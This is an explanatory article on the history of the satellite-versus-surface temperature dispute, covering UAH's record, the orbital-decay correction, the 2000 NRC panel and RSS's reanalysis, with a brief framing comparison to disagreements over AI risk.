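# Conflicts between lines of climate evidence: the satellite temperature discrepancy, the hockey stick, and the comparison with AI risk

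## The evidence lines and what counts as a conflict between them

No single instrument measures the Earth's temperature, so climate scientists rely on thermometers on land and at sea, sensors carried by balloons and satellites, natural records such as tree rings, and computer models of the atmosphere and ocean. Each of these is a line of evidence, meaning a body of data or argument with its own instruments, methods and sources of error. The lines usually agree well enough, but several times since 1990 two respectable ones have contradicted each other. The best-known dispute began that year, when Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) turned satellite readings into a temperature record. They found no obvious warming of the lower atmosphere between 1979 and 1988, although surface thermometers showed rapid warming. Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues (2011)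 count several hundred research papers prompted by the controversy in their history of it, *Tropospheric temperature trends*. Another long argument concerned the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of past temperatures that the US National Research Council reviewed in 2006.

Conflicts like these call for adjudication, meaning any procedure that gives people on both sides a reason to change their estimates. Climate science has found such a procedure for some of its conflicts, often after many years, but not for others. People who disagree about what AI systems can do, or about the chance that they will cause a catastrophe, also have conflicting lines of evidence, and it is an open question whether these people have a comparable procedure. The climate disputes depend on how the instruments work and on some elementary statistics.

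### What each line measures

The surface record combines air temperatures from weather stations, measured about 1.5 to 2 metres above the ground, with sea temperatures measured near the surface by ships and buoys. It goes back to the middle of the nineteenth century. Since then, stations have moved, towns have grown around them and observers have changed their practices. Ships have sampled water both in buckets and at the engine intake. In *What kinds of atmospheric temperature variations can the current observing systems measure*, a chapter of a 2006 US government report, Christy, Seidel and colleagues estimated that intake readings are 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than those from insulated buckets, mainly because the engine room warms the water. A fleet that changes its method can therefore add false warming or cooling to the record.

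A radiosonde is a package of sensors that a weather balloon carries up through the troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere, 8 to 18 km deep depending on latitude) and into the stratosphere above it. About 1,000 stations each launch one or two a day, but coverage is good only over Northern Hemisphere land outside the tropics and around Indonesia and Australia. Each package is expendable, so weather services can easily switch models. When Australian and American stations switched to the Vaisala RS-80, their recorded stratospheric temperatures dropped by 1 to 3 °C because of the change in instrument.

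Since late 1978, polar-orbiting weather satellites have carried the Microwave Sounding Unit (MSU) or its successor. The MSU measures temperature indirectly, from microwaves that oxygen in the air emits, whose strength varies in proportion to temperature. Each reading is an average over a layer many kilometres deep. The channel for the middle troposphere also picks up some of the stratosphere, which has been cooling; scientists remove most of that influence by calculation when they want the lower troposphere alone. Coverage is nearly global. A single reading has a random error of about 0.25 °C, which hardly matters when some 30,000 readings a day are averaged. Averaging does not remove errors that all the readings share. These arise because satellites sink and drift, so that they pass over each place at a different time of day, their instruments heat up and cool down in orbit, and each new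 satellite gives slightly different readings from the one it replaces.

To estimate temperatures from the centuries before thermometers, scientists use proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings and ice cores that were affected by temperature as they formed. Other things, such as rainfall, also affected these records, and scientists have to convert them into temperatures.

Climate models compute how the atmosphere and ocean should respond to greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences. They have long predicted that rising greenhouse gases warm the surface and the troposphere, with the strongest warming high above the tropics, and cool the stratosphere. A model can be wrong because it represents some process badly or because the modellers gave it an inaccurate history of the outside influences. Models also generate internal variability, the fluctuations a climate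 produces by itself. The main example is El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that raises the average global temperature for a year or so. A model's El Niños fall in different years from the real ones, so even a perfect model would not match measured temperatures year by year.

### Trends and their error ranges

Most arguments about recent temperature concern a trend, the slope of a straight line fitted to a temperature series. Trends are given in °C per decade or, equivalently, K per decade. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. *Statistical Issues Regarding Trends*, Tom Wigley's appendix to the same 2006 report, gives a slope of 0.169 °C per decade for the surface record from January 1979 to December 2004, which amounts to 0.44 °C over those 2.6 decades. Hausfather (2026), in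 the website Carbon Brief's annual review *State of the climate*, puts the long-term rate since the 1970s at around 0.2 °C per decade. A straight line has described the surface record fairly well since 1970, although Berkeley Earth's *Global Temperature Report for 2025* finds that the years 2023 to 2025 departed from it markedly.

A single slope can hide how a temperature series changed. Wigley gives the example of a series that cools, jumps upward and then cools again. Its fitted trend may show warming, though the series cooled at nearly every moment.

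Noise is the more common problem. Hausfather estimates that El Niño raised the global average temperature by about 0.12 °C in 2024 and that its cold counterpart, La Niña, lowered it by about 0.05 °C in 2025. The combined difference between the two years is nearly as large as a decade's warming. In a short record, one such event near either end changes the slope of the trend line.

Statisticians express the resulting doubt as a standard error, SE:

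SE² = s² / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s² is roughly the average squared distance of the data from the line, t is time and t̄ is the midpoint of the record. For n evenly spaced readings, the sum in the denominator equals n(n² − 1)/12, which grows with the cube of the record's length. Halving a record therefore multiplies the standard error by about 2.8 if the noise stays the same. The fitted slope plus or minus two standard errors is approximately the 95% confidence interval, the error range that most climate papers report.

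Warm months tend to follow warm months, so 312 monthly values hold much less information than 312 independent values would. The usual remedy is to replace the number of months, n, with an effective sample size, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between one month's departure from the trend line and the next month's. If r is 0.8, an illustrative value, 312 months count as about 35, and the error range roughly triples.

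In *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences in layer-average atmospheric temperature*, Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000) fitted temperature trends by least squares and by a method that minimises absolute instead of squared distances. For 1979 to 1993, the early satellite years, the choice of method alone could shift a lower-tropospheric trend by more than 0.10 °C per decade, but for 1959 to 1996 it generally made less than 0.05 °C of difference. Once they allowed for the correlation between successive values, virtually none of the 1979–1993 trends in deep layers of the atmosphere differed significantly from zero. Their error ranges for the lower troposphere also included the warming that models projected, so fifteen years of data could not distinguish a flat trend from the projected one.

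### Homogenisation and structural uncertainty

All of this concerns scatter about a line and assumes the readings are sound. They seldom are, because weather services built their networks to forecast the weather. Replacing a thermometer with one that reads a tenth of a degree higher does little harm to the next day's forecast, but a few such changes can swamp a trend of 0.2 °C per decade. At Camborne in Cornwall, the British weather service used four successive types of radiosonde between 1958 and 2009, which was typical of its stations.

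Homogenisation means removing such jumps and drifts. An analyst may compare a station with its neighbours, or two satellites during the months when both were flying, and then shift one part of the record to match the other. Christy and colleagues concede that the adjustments are complicated, sometimes as large as the trend itself, and dependent on expert judgement. No one can check the adjustments against a fixed standard, because no instrument of constant, known accuracy ran alongside the old ones.

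Two competent groups can therefore make different, defensible choices and arrive at different trends. This spread is structural uncertainty. *Uncertainties in Climate Trends* (Thorne, Parker and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes it from parametric uncertainty, the remaining doubt about numerical values inside one chosen method. Christy co-wrote the paper with, among others, Carl Mears of Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a Californian group with a competing satellite record. In the paper's example, the middle troposphere, three groups started from identical satellite readings, and their trends differed by about as much as the trend itself. The University of Maryland group first reported 0.24 °C per decade, then lowered this to 0.17 after allowing for the temperature of the instrument's body. Within UAH's own method, the trend varied over a range of 0.08 °C per decade depending on which satellites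 were spliced together.

They reasoned that structural uncertainty has no upper limit when only one dataset exists, because nobody knows what result another reasonable method would have given. They thought at least three independent datasets were probably needed. They also warned against using climate models to pick the correct dataset, since that could discard the observations that would expose a fault in the models. They cited the ozone hole as an example of the danger. Automated screening threw out low ozone readings over Antarctica, and scientists took several years longer to recognise the ozone loss.

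The surface records now agree with one another much more closely than the satellite records do. Hausfather finds strong agreement among eight surface datasets since 1970. Among the satellite records for the lower troposphere, the RSS version warms at about the surface rate, while those of UAH and of STAR, a centre of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, have warmed considerably more slowly since the early 2000s. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives a trend of +0.16 °C per decade since December 1978. The surface agreement calls for a little caution. It reduces doubt about the processing more than doubt about the measurements, because the groups use many of the same thermometer readings and can share the same faults.

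### When a difference is a conflict

Two lines of evidence can conflict because they measure different things. Thermometers at head height and satellite averages over several kilometres of air can show different trends. Two records with different coverage can also disagree. Santer and his colleagues found that the satellite trend could shift by up to 0.06 °C per decade when they used only the places where balloon data existed.

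One or both lines may also contain an error. Immler, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Reference Quality Upper-Air Measurements*, a guide for a planned network of high-accuracy balloon stations, hold that in practice only agreement between methods based on very different physics justifies believing that all systematic errors are gone. Even agreement can mislead. Balloon and satellite trends in the lower troposphere once matched to within 0.03 °C per decade, and Santer and colleagues suspected that part of the match was luck.

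The remaining possibility is that the theory linking the two lines is wrong. Comparing a surface trend with a tropospheric one requires some expectation of how they relate, and that expectation comes from physics and models. In the tropics, theory predicts that the air aloft warms faster than the surface. Thorne and colleagues, in their 2011 history, say that a mismatch there means either that the real climate has a mechanism every model misses or that errors remain in the measurements. A significance test can show that a record and a hypothesis do not fit together, but it cannot show which explanation is right, because, as Wigley points out, flawed data may be the reason for the mismatch.

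Before anyone looks for a cause, there has to be something to explain. Suppose record A has a trend of 0.20 °C per decade and record B a trend of 0.08, each with a 95% range of ±0.08. A's range runs from 0.12 to 0.28 and B's from 0.00 to 0.16. The ranges overlap, and many readers would conclude that there is no conflict. They would be wrong. Each standard error is 0.04, and if the errors are independent the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057. It is smaller than the two added together because chance seldom pushes both records to opposite extremes at once. The gap of 0.12 is more than twice 0.057. Immler and colleagues offer a vocabulary for such comparisons, applied here to several made-up values of B:

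| Trend of B (A is 0.20) | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.7 | consistent |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.4 | suspicious, but still in agreement |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.1 | significantly different |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 3.2 | inconsistent |

If the two underlying trends were the same, chance would produce a gap of more than one standard error in 32% of comparisons, more than two in 4.5%, and more than three in 0.27%.

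The table assumes that the noise in A is independent of the noise in B. That is reasonable when A is a model run and B a set of measurements. But two records of the real atmosphere contain the same El Niños and volcanic eruptions, so the proper test subtracts B from A month by month, which cancels most of the shared noise, and fits a line to the differences. In the second row, for example, B is 0.12 and the verdict is agreement, but if the difference series has a trend of 0.08 ± 0.03, the two records conflict. The separate error ranges overlapped for almost all the real datasets that Santer and colleagues compared, yet the difference series showed significant disagreement in roughly 30% of the lower-tropospheric comparisons.

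An apparent conflict can also disappear once the uncertainty from data processing is counted. Suppose the published trend for B is 0.08, and two more groups reprocess the same raw data with equally defensible methods and get 0.14 and 0.21. The first version of B still differs significantly from A, but the instruments' measurements may be consistent. Published error ranges often cover only the scatter about the trend line, so readers who take them for the whole uncertainty will find conflicts where there are none.

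### Four questions for each dispute

A significant difference between lines of evidence starts a dispute but does not settle it. Asking the same four questions about each dispute makes them easier to compare.

- **What disagreed?** Two instruments, two treatments of one instrument's data, or a measurement and a model call for different remedies.
- **Who found the cause?** It may have been the team that built the record, a rival or an outsider, and that bears on how far correction depends on other people having the raw data.
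- **What evidence decided it?** A mistake in a formula, which both sides can check in an afternoon, has a different force from a new set of measurements or another ten years of record.
- **Who accepted the result?** If only the winning side did, no adjudication took place, however good the evidence was.

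## The satellite record that showed cooling, and the orbital-decay correction of 1998

Spencer and Christy built their record from old weather data that hardly anyone valued. Spencer worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and Christy at the university there. In 1989 they began to study readings from the TIROS-N weather satellites, which lasted about four years each. Christy (1997), in *Testimony of John R. Christy*, a statement to a US Senate committee, recalled that they got the data partly by luck. He telephoned the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado one week before it began copying its satellite archive to a new storage system. NCAR pulled out the 2% he wanted and charged only for the extra work. A data centre that charged full costs had quoted over $1 million, which was too much for a speculative idea.

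No satellite lasted long enough to show a climate trend, so Spencer and Christy had to join the records of successive satellites. The US weather agency NOAA tried to keep two satellites working at once, one crossing the equator in the morning and one in the afternoon. Spencer and Christy removed the seasonal cycle from each satellite's readings, then matched each new satellite to the old one over the months when both were flying, one pair at a time. If one satellite's readings drifted slowly, the error carried over to the next satellite, because they had matched it to readings that were already wrong.

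Spencer and Christy's 1990 paper in *Science* reported no obvious warming in the first ten years of the satellite record and claimed that satellites could measure the long-term temperature of the globe accurately. The Science News headline, *Satellites Find No Global Warming in 1980s* (1990), was unqualified, but the two men were more cautious, at least with reporters. In the Bangor Daily News' *Weather data shows no sign of greenhouse global warming*, Christy warned that a ten-year segment need not match the longer trend and said he expected a trend to show by the turn of the century. According to Thorne and colleagues, other scientists soon cautioned in *Science* against drawing firm conclusions from a single decade. Spencer and Christy agreed that the question needed more study but disputed the importance of the specific objections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)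 took nearly the opposite view of the same data in its first report, also from 1990. It noted that the satellite, balloon and surface temperatures rose and fell together and judged the agreement excellent for so short a period.

### The retrieval

Oxygen emits microwaves at frequencies around 60 GHz. It is a good gas to use because it is evenly mixed through the atmosphere and its concentration hardly changes. MSU channel 2, the one at issue here, receives at 53.74 GHz. From orbit it picks up emission from every height, in unequal shares. Air near the ground is dense and emits a great deal, but the air above absorbs much of that before it escapes to space. Air in the stratosphere has a clear path to space, but there is little of it. The largest share therefore comes from in between. The weighting function is the curve that gives each height's share. For channel 2 it centres on about 7 km,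 with tails that reach the ground and extend well into the stratosphere. This channel is used to produce TMT, the middle-troposphere temperature, which papers of the 1990s call MSU 2.

The upper tail lets in the cooling of the stratosphere, then about 0.5 °C per decade, and its brief warmings after volcanic eruptions. In 1992 Spencer and Christy published a way of removing most of its influence, in *Precision and radiosonde validation of satellite gridpoint temperature anomalies*. The MSU scans from side to side as it flies and takes readings at eleven positions, from straight down to a slant of about 55° from the vertical. A slanting ray crosses more air, which absorbs more of the emission from below, so the weighting function of the outer views peaks somewhat higher. The outer views therefore contain more stratosphere than the inner ones, and subtracting one from the other can cancel it:

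T2R = 4TN − 3TL

TN is the temperature from the views nearer to straight down (near-nadir), 22° to 33° from the vertical. TL is the temperature from the views nearer to the Earth's visible edge (near-limb), 44° to 55° from the vertical. T2R is the lower-troposphere temperature, now called TLT, and its weighting function peaks at an altitude of 3 to 3.5 km.

Because the two coefficients differ by one, a change that is the same in both views changes the result by the same amount. If the whole column of air warms by 0.1 °C, both views and the result rise by 0.1 °C. If instead only the stratosphere cools, lowering TN by 0.03 °C and TL by 0.04 °C (invented numbers), the formula gives −0.12 + 0.12, which is zero.

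The formula also multiplies errors. An error of 0.01 °C in TN alone becomes 0.04 °C in the result, and the same error in TL alone becomes −0.03 °C. If both views have independent random errors of equal size, the result has five times that error, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Spencer and Christy wrote in 1992 that the method magnified a small difference between two large numbers. Hurrell and Trenberth (1998), in *Difficulties in Obtaining Reliable Temperature Trends*, put the noise in TLT at three times that in TMT. They also reported that the surface supplies nearly 20% of the TLT signal over land and 10% over the ocean, about double its share in TMT. A change in soil moisture can therefore look like a change in air temperature.

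At first TLT showed slight warming, with a trend of +0.039 °C per decade for 1979 to 1990, against +0.022 for channel 2 alone. Within a few years the trend had become negative. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 cooled the troposphere more than the surface, which lowered the end of the record. UAH had also removed a false warming from the satellite NOAA-11, whose equator-crossing time had drifted by four hours.

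### The conflict in numbers

From 1979 to 1995, the surface record showed warming of 0.13 °C per decade, while the TLT record showed cooling of 0.05 °C per decade. The difference of 0.18 °C per decade adds up to about 0.3 °C over the seventeen years. In the tropics, the surface record showed warming of 0.10 °C per decade and the TLT record showed cooling of 0.11 °C.

It was not obvious which record was wrong. Christy told the senators that balloon measurements supported the satellite record. One global set of more than 300 balloon stations gave a trend of −0.04 °C per decade from 1979 to 1996, the same as the satellite trend. The IPCC's second report, in 1995, treated the remaining biases in the satellite data as minimal. Christy could also explain part of the gap without assuming an error in either record. Over continents, surface air temperature varies more than the temperature of the deep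 layer above it, while over oceans it varies less. In those years the air over land had warmed while the air over the oceans had cooled, so the surface average rose relative to the satellite average.

Hurrell and Trenberth, both at NCAR, accepted that physical differences accounted for much of the discrepancy, but they were less convinced by the balloon evidence. Earlier researchers had sampled the satellite data only near the 63 stations of one widely used balloon network, and there TLT cooled by 0.1 °C per decade relative to the balloons, so the match between the two global averages could have been a coincidence.

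Meanwhile, people had begun using the satellite trend in political arguments. Hurrell and Trenberth complained that some cited it as "proof" that the world was not warming and that thermometers could not be trusted. In testimony on the UN climate treaty, published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, one witness called the satellite data "our only truly global record" of lower-atmosphere temperature. Christy told the Senate committee that he strongly disagreed with those who took the data to mean that global warming was unimportant, but he also said the slower warming gave "the security of time" and perhaps removed the sense of urgency for people who wanted controls on greenhouse gases.

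In 1994, Christy and his colleague Richard McNider subtracted the effects of El Niño and volcanoes from TLT and found an underlying warming of 0.09 °C per decade. They compared this with model rates of 0.3 to 0.4 and concluded that the real world was warming at a quarter of the predicted speed. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt criticised the comparison in a 2023 post in the *John Christy* archive of RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. He pointed out that the model runs they cited did not simulate the actual 1980s, and said a fairer expectation would have been 0.10 to 0.15. When he repeated the calculation for the same years with a later UAH version, the underlying trend was 0.15 rather than 0.09.

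### Hurrell and Trenberth's two jumps

*Spurious trends in satellite MSU temperatures from merging different satellite records*, published by Hurrell and Trenberth in *Nature* in March 1997, made the first detailed case that the cooling was an artefact of the satellites. They concentrated on the tropics, where air temperature closely follows sea temperature. They worked out how TLT responded to sea temperature from 1982 to 1991 and subtracted that response from the whole record, which should have left only noise if the satellites were sound.

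Instead the remainder dropped twice, in about June 1981 and August 1991, according to a statistical test for sudden changes in the fuller 1998 analysis. Both drops coincided with a change of satellites. TLT was about 0.23 °C too warm before the first drop and about 0.12 °C too cold after the second. Removing these two offsets changed the tropical trend from −0.11 to +0.08 °C per decade. Sea temperature then explained 81% of the variation in TLT, up from 61%. TLT rose by about 1.3 °C for every degree at the sea surface, roughly as expected from the physics of moist tropical air at that height.

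They also had some evidence from weather balloons. At Alice Springs in Australia, TLT fell sharply relative to the local balloon measurements in mid-1991, although the station had reported no change of instruments between 1989 and 1993. TMT did not show this drop. NOAA-12 replaced NOAA-10 in 1991, but the two satellites had barely overlapped, so UAH had matched both to NOAA-11, whose orbit was drifting. Hurrell and Trenberth estimated that the offset between any two satellites was known only to about ±0.1 °C in the tropics, an uncertainty easily large enough to distort a trend after several satellite records were joined. In *When Satellites Mislead*, a 1997 National Science Foundation press release, Hurrell said the data were excellent for comparing one year with another but not necessarily for long-term trends.

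UAH rejected these criticisms. In *How accurate are satellite 'thermometers'?*, published in *Nature*, Christy, Spencer and Braswell (1997) replied that weather balloons, a direct measurement, confirmed the satellites' long-term accuracy, whereas the case against them was indirect. Christy also told the Senate committee that his critics had used no observations from the atmosphere. He plotted tropical temperatures from NOAA-6 and NOAA-7 separately, and the series looked the same with or without NOAA-7, so he argued that adding that satellite could not have caused the 1981 drop.

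This was a reasonable reply to the claim that a bad splice had caused the 1981 jump, and Hurrell and Trenberth admitted that they could not fully explain the jump's size. But two satellites flying at the same time can agree and both be wrong if something affects them in the same way.

### Falling satellites

Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems found such a fault and reported it in *Nature* in August 1998. They started from an oddity in the satellite data. In the tropics, the middle layer (TMT) had warmed by 0.05 °C per decade while the lower layer (TLT) had cooled by 0.11 °C per decade. Balloon trends differed much less with height, at −0.01 °C per decade at 1.4 km, −0.07 at 3.0 km and −0.05 at 5.6 km. If anything, TLT should have warmed relative to TMT, because about a fifth of TLT's signal came from the ground, which was warming, and TMT included some of the cooling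 stratosphere.

Wentz and Schabel examined the trends in TN and TL separately. In the tropics, TN had risen by 0.05 °C per decade and TL by 0.10. Both views showed warming, but the formula gives 4(0.05) − 3(0.10) = −0.10 °C per decade, or −0.11 with unrounded trends. The cooling came entirely from TL rising faster than TN. The layers the two views observe have centres only about 1 km apart, so the atmosphere was unlikely to have caused this difference.

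The satellites were losing height because of drag from the trace of air at their altitude. The drag increases in the active phase of the Sun's eleven-year cycle, when extra ultraviolet light heats the upper atmosphere. Tracking data from NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed the satellites sinking by about 2 km a year in active periods and 0.3 km a year in quiet ones. Over the seventeen years they lost 20 km, or 1.2 km a year on average. Each new satellite started from a higher orbit, but UAH's procedure shifted its readings to match those of its sinking predecessor, so the effect of the lost height accumulated in the record.

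A lower satellite sees the ground at a different angle. The instrument's scan angle φ, measured from straight down, is fixed. The angle θ at which its line of sight meets the curved surface, measured from the vertical there, depends also on the altitude h and the Earth's radius R:

sin θ = (1 + h/R) sin φ

When h falls, so does θ. For a small loss of height Δh, the change in θ, in radians, is tan θ × Δh/(R + h). The tangent grows quickly with the angle, so the outer views change most. For an orbit about 850 km up that sinks 1.2 km a year, θ falls by roughly 0.005° a year in the near-nadir views and 0.011° in the near-limb views. Wentz and Schabel's figures were 0.0049° and 0.0120°. The near-limb view had moved by only a fifth of a degree in seventeen years, but a steeper ray crosses less air, so the instrument picks up radiation from slightly deeper in the atmosphere, where it is warmer.

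They then calculated how much false warming these angles produce, using a standard model of how microwaves pass through air. It came to +0.008 °C per decade in TN and +0.052 in TL. Put into the formula:

4(0.008) − 3(0.052) = 0.032 − 0.156 = −0.124

Orbital decay made both views read slightly too warm, but it made the trend in the product derived from them too low by about 0.12 °C per decade. Correcting for this changed the global trend from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade and the tropical trend from −0.11 to +0.01. The correction hardly depended on latitude or on whether the satellite was over land or sea, and Wentz and Schabel put its error at ±0.01. Orbital decay should also make TL warm relative to TN by 0.044 °C per decade, which is close to the observed 0.05 that they had set out to explain.

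They checked the explanation against the timing. Because orbital decay barely affects TMT, they used it as a reference and compared the difference between TLT and TMT with the loss of altitude. After smoothing, the correlation was 0.91. Any two series that decline over seventeen years will correlate to some extent, so the correlation alone is limited evidence. The shape of the curves is more convincing. The satellites dropped steeply in 1979–83, levelled off, and dropped steeply again in 1989–92. Both drops came during high solar activity, and TLT cooled relative to TMT in the same two periods.

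Hurrell and Trenberth's dates, 1981 and 1991, both fall inside these periods. They were right that the tropical cooling was false and had roughly the right years, but at least part of what they took for sudden jumps when the satellites changed was probably a gradual decline over several years. Christy's comparison of NOAA-6 with NOAA-7 could not have exposed this decline, because the same thin air was dragging on both satellites.

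### The gap that remained

| Trend 1979–1995, °C per decade | Globe | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| TLT as published | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Correction for orbital decay | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| TLT corrected | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Gap to the surface after correction | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The correction removed two thirds of the global gap. In the tropics it removed somewhat more than half, and the remaining gap is harder to explain because the air aloft should warm faster than the surface there. Hurrell and Trenberth's two offsets would have given a tropical trend of +0.08, so orbital decay did not account for everything they thought was wrong. People who doubted that warming was a serious problem could also point to the remaining gap, and the Cato Institute later observed that the corrected trend was still only about half the trend measured by thermometers.

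The balloon data were now a problem for Wentz and Schabel's correction. UAH had cited the balloons' agreement with a TLT trend of about −0.05, which the correction changed to +0.07. Part of the gap arose because TLT includes a contribution from the ground, which balloons do not measure. Adding a surface layer to the balloon data raised the comparable balloon trend to −0.02, which left a difference of 0.09. Christy estimated the satellite error at ±0.05 with 80% confidence, and the balloon error was ±0.10 with 95% confidence. If both errors are normally distributed, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which Immler and colleagues would class as suspicious but still in agreement. A month-by-month comparison would be a stricter test.

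By the same arithmetic, the new trend's error of ±0.05 at 80% confidence is about ±0.08 at 95%, so its value of +0.07 could not be distinguished from zero. Wentz and Schabel advised against putting much weight on the exact value. They warned that TLT was extrapolated downwards from the middle troposphere, and that other subtle effects nobody had yet modelled could shift the trend again. They wanted a closer examination of the data and a more rigorous error analysis.

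The orbital-decay effect is a good example of a correction that both sides could check. It required the published formula, public tracking data and a standard calculation of how microwaves travel through air, and the people who found it had not built the record. The correction came six years after the formula was published. An Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Atmospheric Cooling Figures on Warm Side, Research Finds* reported on the day of publication that scientists on both sides agreed Wentz had found a real problem. They still disagreed about how to revise the temperatures and what the revision meant, and according to the story, "no one is changing his or her overall position."

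The satellite dispute continued after the orbital-decay error was found, although many later accounts say that finding it removed the cooling and settled the matter. UAH added a correction for orbital decay to its next version, but other adjustments offset most of it. While making the repair, UAH also introduced a sign error, which RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005) traces to 1998 and which went unnoticed for seven years.

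## Why the satellite discrepancy lasted until 2006

UAH accepted that its satellites were sinking. Wentz had sent Christy and Spencer his results before he published them, and they called the finding important. Christy, Spencer and Braswell (2000), in *MSU Tropospheric Temperatures*, presented a new version of their record that corrected for the sinking. The correction added almost 0.10 °C per decade to the TLT trend over 1979 to 1998, slightly less than Wentz and Schabel's 0.12, mainly because the satellites lost little height after 1995. The previous version had a trend of +0.03, so this correction alone would have raised the trend to about +0.13. The new trend was +0.06 because UAH also corrected other errors it had found, which lowered the trend by about 0.07.

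### UAH's offsetting corrections

One error came from drift in the time of day at which each satellite measured. NOAA gave its afternoon satellites a small push so that they would drift only towards evening. NOAA-11's measurement time therefore moved from about 14:00 to about 18:00, and its readings changed with the time of day.

UAH measured this effect with the instrument's sideways scan. At the equator, the local time at one end of a scan is about 80 minutes later than at the other, so the difference between the two ends shows how the readings change with the hour. From millions of these differences, UAH concluded that the outer views cooled faster than the inner ones as a satellite drifted. Because the TLT formula subtracts three times the outer view, this extra cooling made TLT too warm, so UAH removed about 0.03 °C per decade from its trend. RSS later found a mistake in this correction.

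The other error came from the temperature of the instrument. During every scan the MSU measures two references, empty space at 2.7 K and a warm onboard plate fitted with temperature sensors. Scientists convert the Earth readings into temperatures by interpolating between the two, with a small correction for the instrument's slightly nonlinear response. UAH found that the results still depended on how warm the instrument was. The afternoon satellites drifted into more sunlight, their instruments heated up, and their readings showed warming that had not happened. For each satellite UAH estimated a coefficient, the false warming in the readings for every degree of warming in the instrument. It estimated the coefficients together, using more than 4,000 days on which two satellites were observing at once. NOAA-9 had a coefficient of 0.095, and no other satellite's exceeded 0.04.

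Christy and his colleagues could also explain why the previous version had agreed so well with the balloons without any correction for orbital decay. Two errors had made its temperatures for 1984 and 1985 too low. They had corrected NOAA-7 for drift by copying the behaviour of NOAA-11, whose false warming came partly from its hot instrument, and so had removed too much warming. They had also left NOAA-9 uncorrected and matched it to the other satellites in the last year of its life, after its instrument had warmed, which made its early readings too cold. Because these cold years fell in the first half of the record, they raised its trend and hid much of the false cooling from the falling orbits. The new version fixed both errors at the same time as it added the orbital correction, which removed this upward bias.

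The new version addressed one of the critics' main objections. TLT now warmed slightly faster than TMT (+0.06 against +0.04 °C per decade), as expected if TMT includes some signal from the lower stratosphere, which cooled by 0.49 °C per decade.

Adding 1998, a year with a very strong El Niño, changed the TLT trend from −0.01 to +0.06 °C per decade. UAH put the measurement error at ±0.06 with 95% confidence and supported this with a comparison at 97 balloon stations under US control, where the satellite and balloon trends for 1979 to 1994 agreed to within 0.005. But both trends were about +0.16 at these stations, while the global satellite trend for those years was −0.01, so the best test of the record covered an area that was not representative of the globe.

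### The National Research Council panel of 2000

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a panel on the remaining gap. Its eleven members, listed in the council's *Reconciling Observations of Global Temperature Change* (2000), included the main opponents, with Christy and Spencer serving alongside Wentz and Trenberth. Other members included Santer, chosen for his work on trends; James Hansen, who headed a NASA climate institute; and David Parker, who worked on balloon records at the British weather service. John Wallace, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, chaired the panel. It worked for nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Warming Real, Panel Says*.

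The panel estimated that the surface had warmed by 0.25 to 0.4 °C between 1979 and 1998, and the lower to middle troposphere by 0.0 to 0.2 °C. The ranges came from applying several trend methods to several versions of the data. The panel, whose members included Christy and Spencer, called the surface warming "undoubtedly real" and rejected the claim that satellites had shown the thermometers to be wrong.

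The National Research Council panel was much less certain about the gap itself. It judged that at least part of the difference was "probably real", because the surface and the air above it can respond differently to the same influences over twenty years. Volcanic eruptions had cooled the troposphere in that period, and the loss of ozone from the stratosphere may have done so too. But the panel found the uncertainty in the trends almost as large as the gap, and it could not identify measurement errors, model faults or the short record as the main cause. Models that included volcanoes and ozone came closer to the measurements but still had the troposphere warming at least as fast as the surface. Science News' *Globe warms atmosphere keeps its cool* reported that the panel had given ammunition to both sides.

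The panel's chair soon tested whether the climate's own fluctuations could have caused the gap. Hegerl and Wallace (2002), in *Influence of Patterns of Climate Variability*, compared surface and satellite temperatures with known patterns such as El Niño. These patterns explained much of the gap's variation from month to month and year to year but only a small fraction of its trend. In the tropics, the combination of strong surface warming and almost no warming aloft was extremely unusual compared with a climate model's internal variability. Balloon data showed no overall trend in the gap between 1964 and 1998, because it had shrunk before the satellite era and grown during it. The remaining explanations were a slow fluctuation that no one understood, a fault in the measurements, or a fault in the model.

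One of the National Research Council panel's recommendations was that the agencies release raw as well as processed data, in a form that would let several groups repeat the processing of widely used records. The panel gave the satellite record as its example. At the time, nearly everyone who wanted a satellite temperature trend was using UAH's.

### A second satellite record

Before RSS, there had been one alternative to UAH's satellite record, produced in the late 1990s by a group led by C. Prabhakara. It showed substantially more warming than UAH's, but the group did not keep it up to date, and Thorne and colleagues think this limited its use. The lasting competitor came from RSS. For *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record* (2003), Mears, Schabel and Wentz went back to the raw instrument counts from all nine satellites to avoid inheriting any of UAH's processing.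 They began with TMT because the TLT formula amplifies noise.

For 1979 to 2001 they found a global trend of +0.097 °C per decade, where UAH had +0.009. The two records varied almost identically from year to year. Most of the difference in trend came from a nearly abrupt shift between 1985 and 1987, and the rest built up slowly between 1991 and 1995, when the NOAA-11 satellite was drifting.

NOAA-9 linked the earlier and later satellites in 1985–87, but it and NOAA-10 gave usable readings together for only about three months. Because this join lies near the middle of the record, an error there shifts all the readings on one side of it relative to the other. Mears and his colleagues calculated that an error of 0.1 °C in the offset between the two satellites would change the trend of the whole record by 0.06 °C per decade.

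Both groups knew that NOAA-9's instrument had warmed, and RSS adopted UAH's equation for correcting the effect:

measured temperature = true temperature + offset + α × instrument temperature + noise

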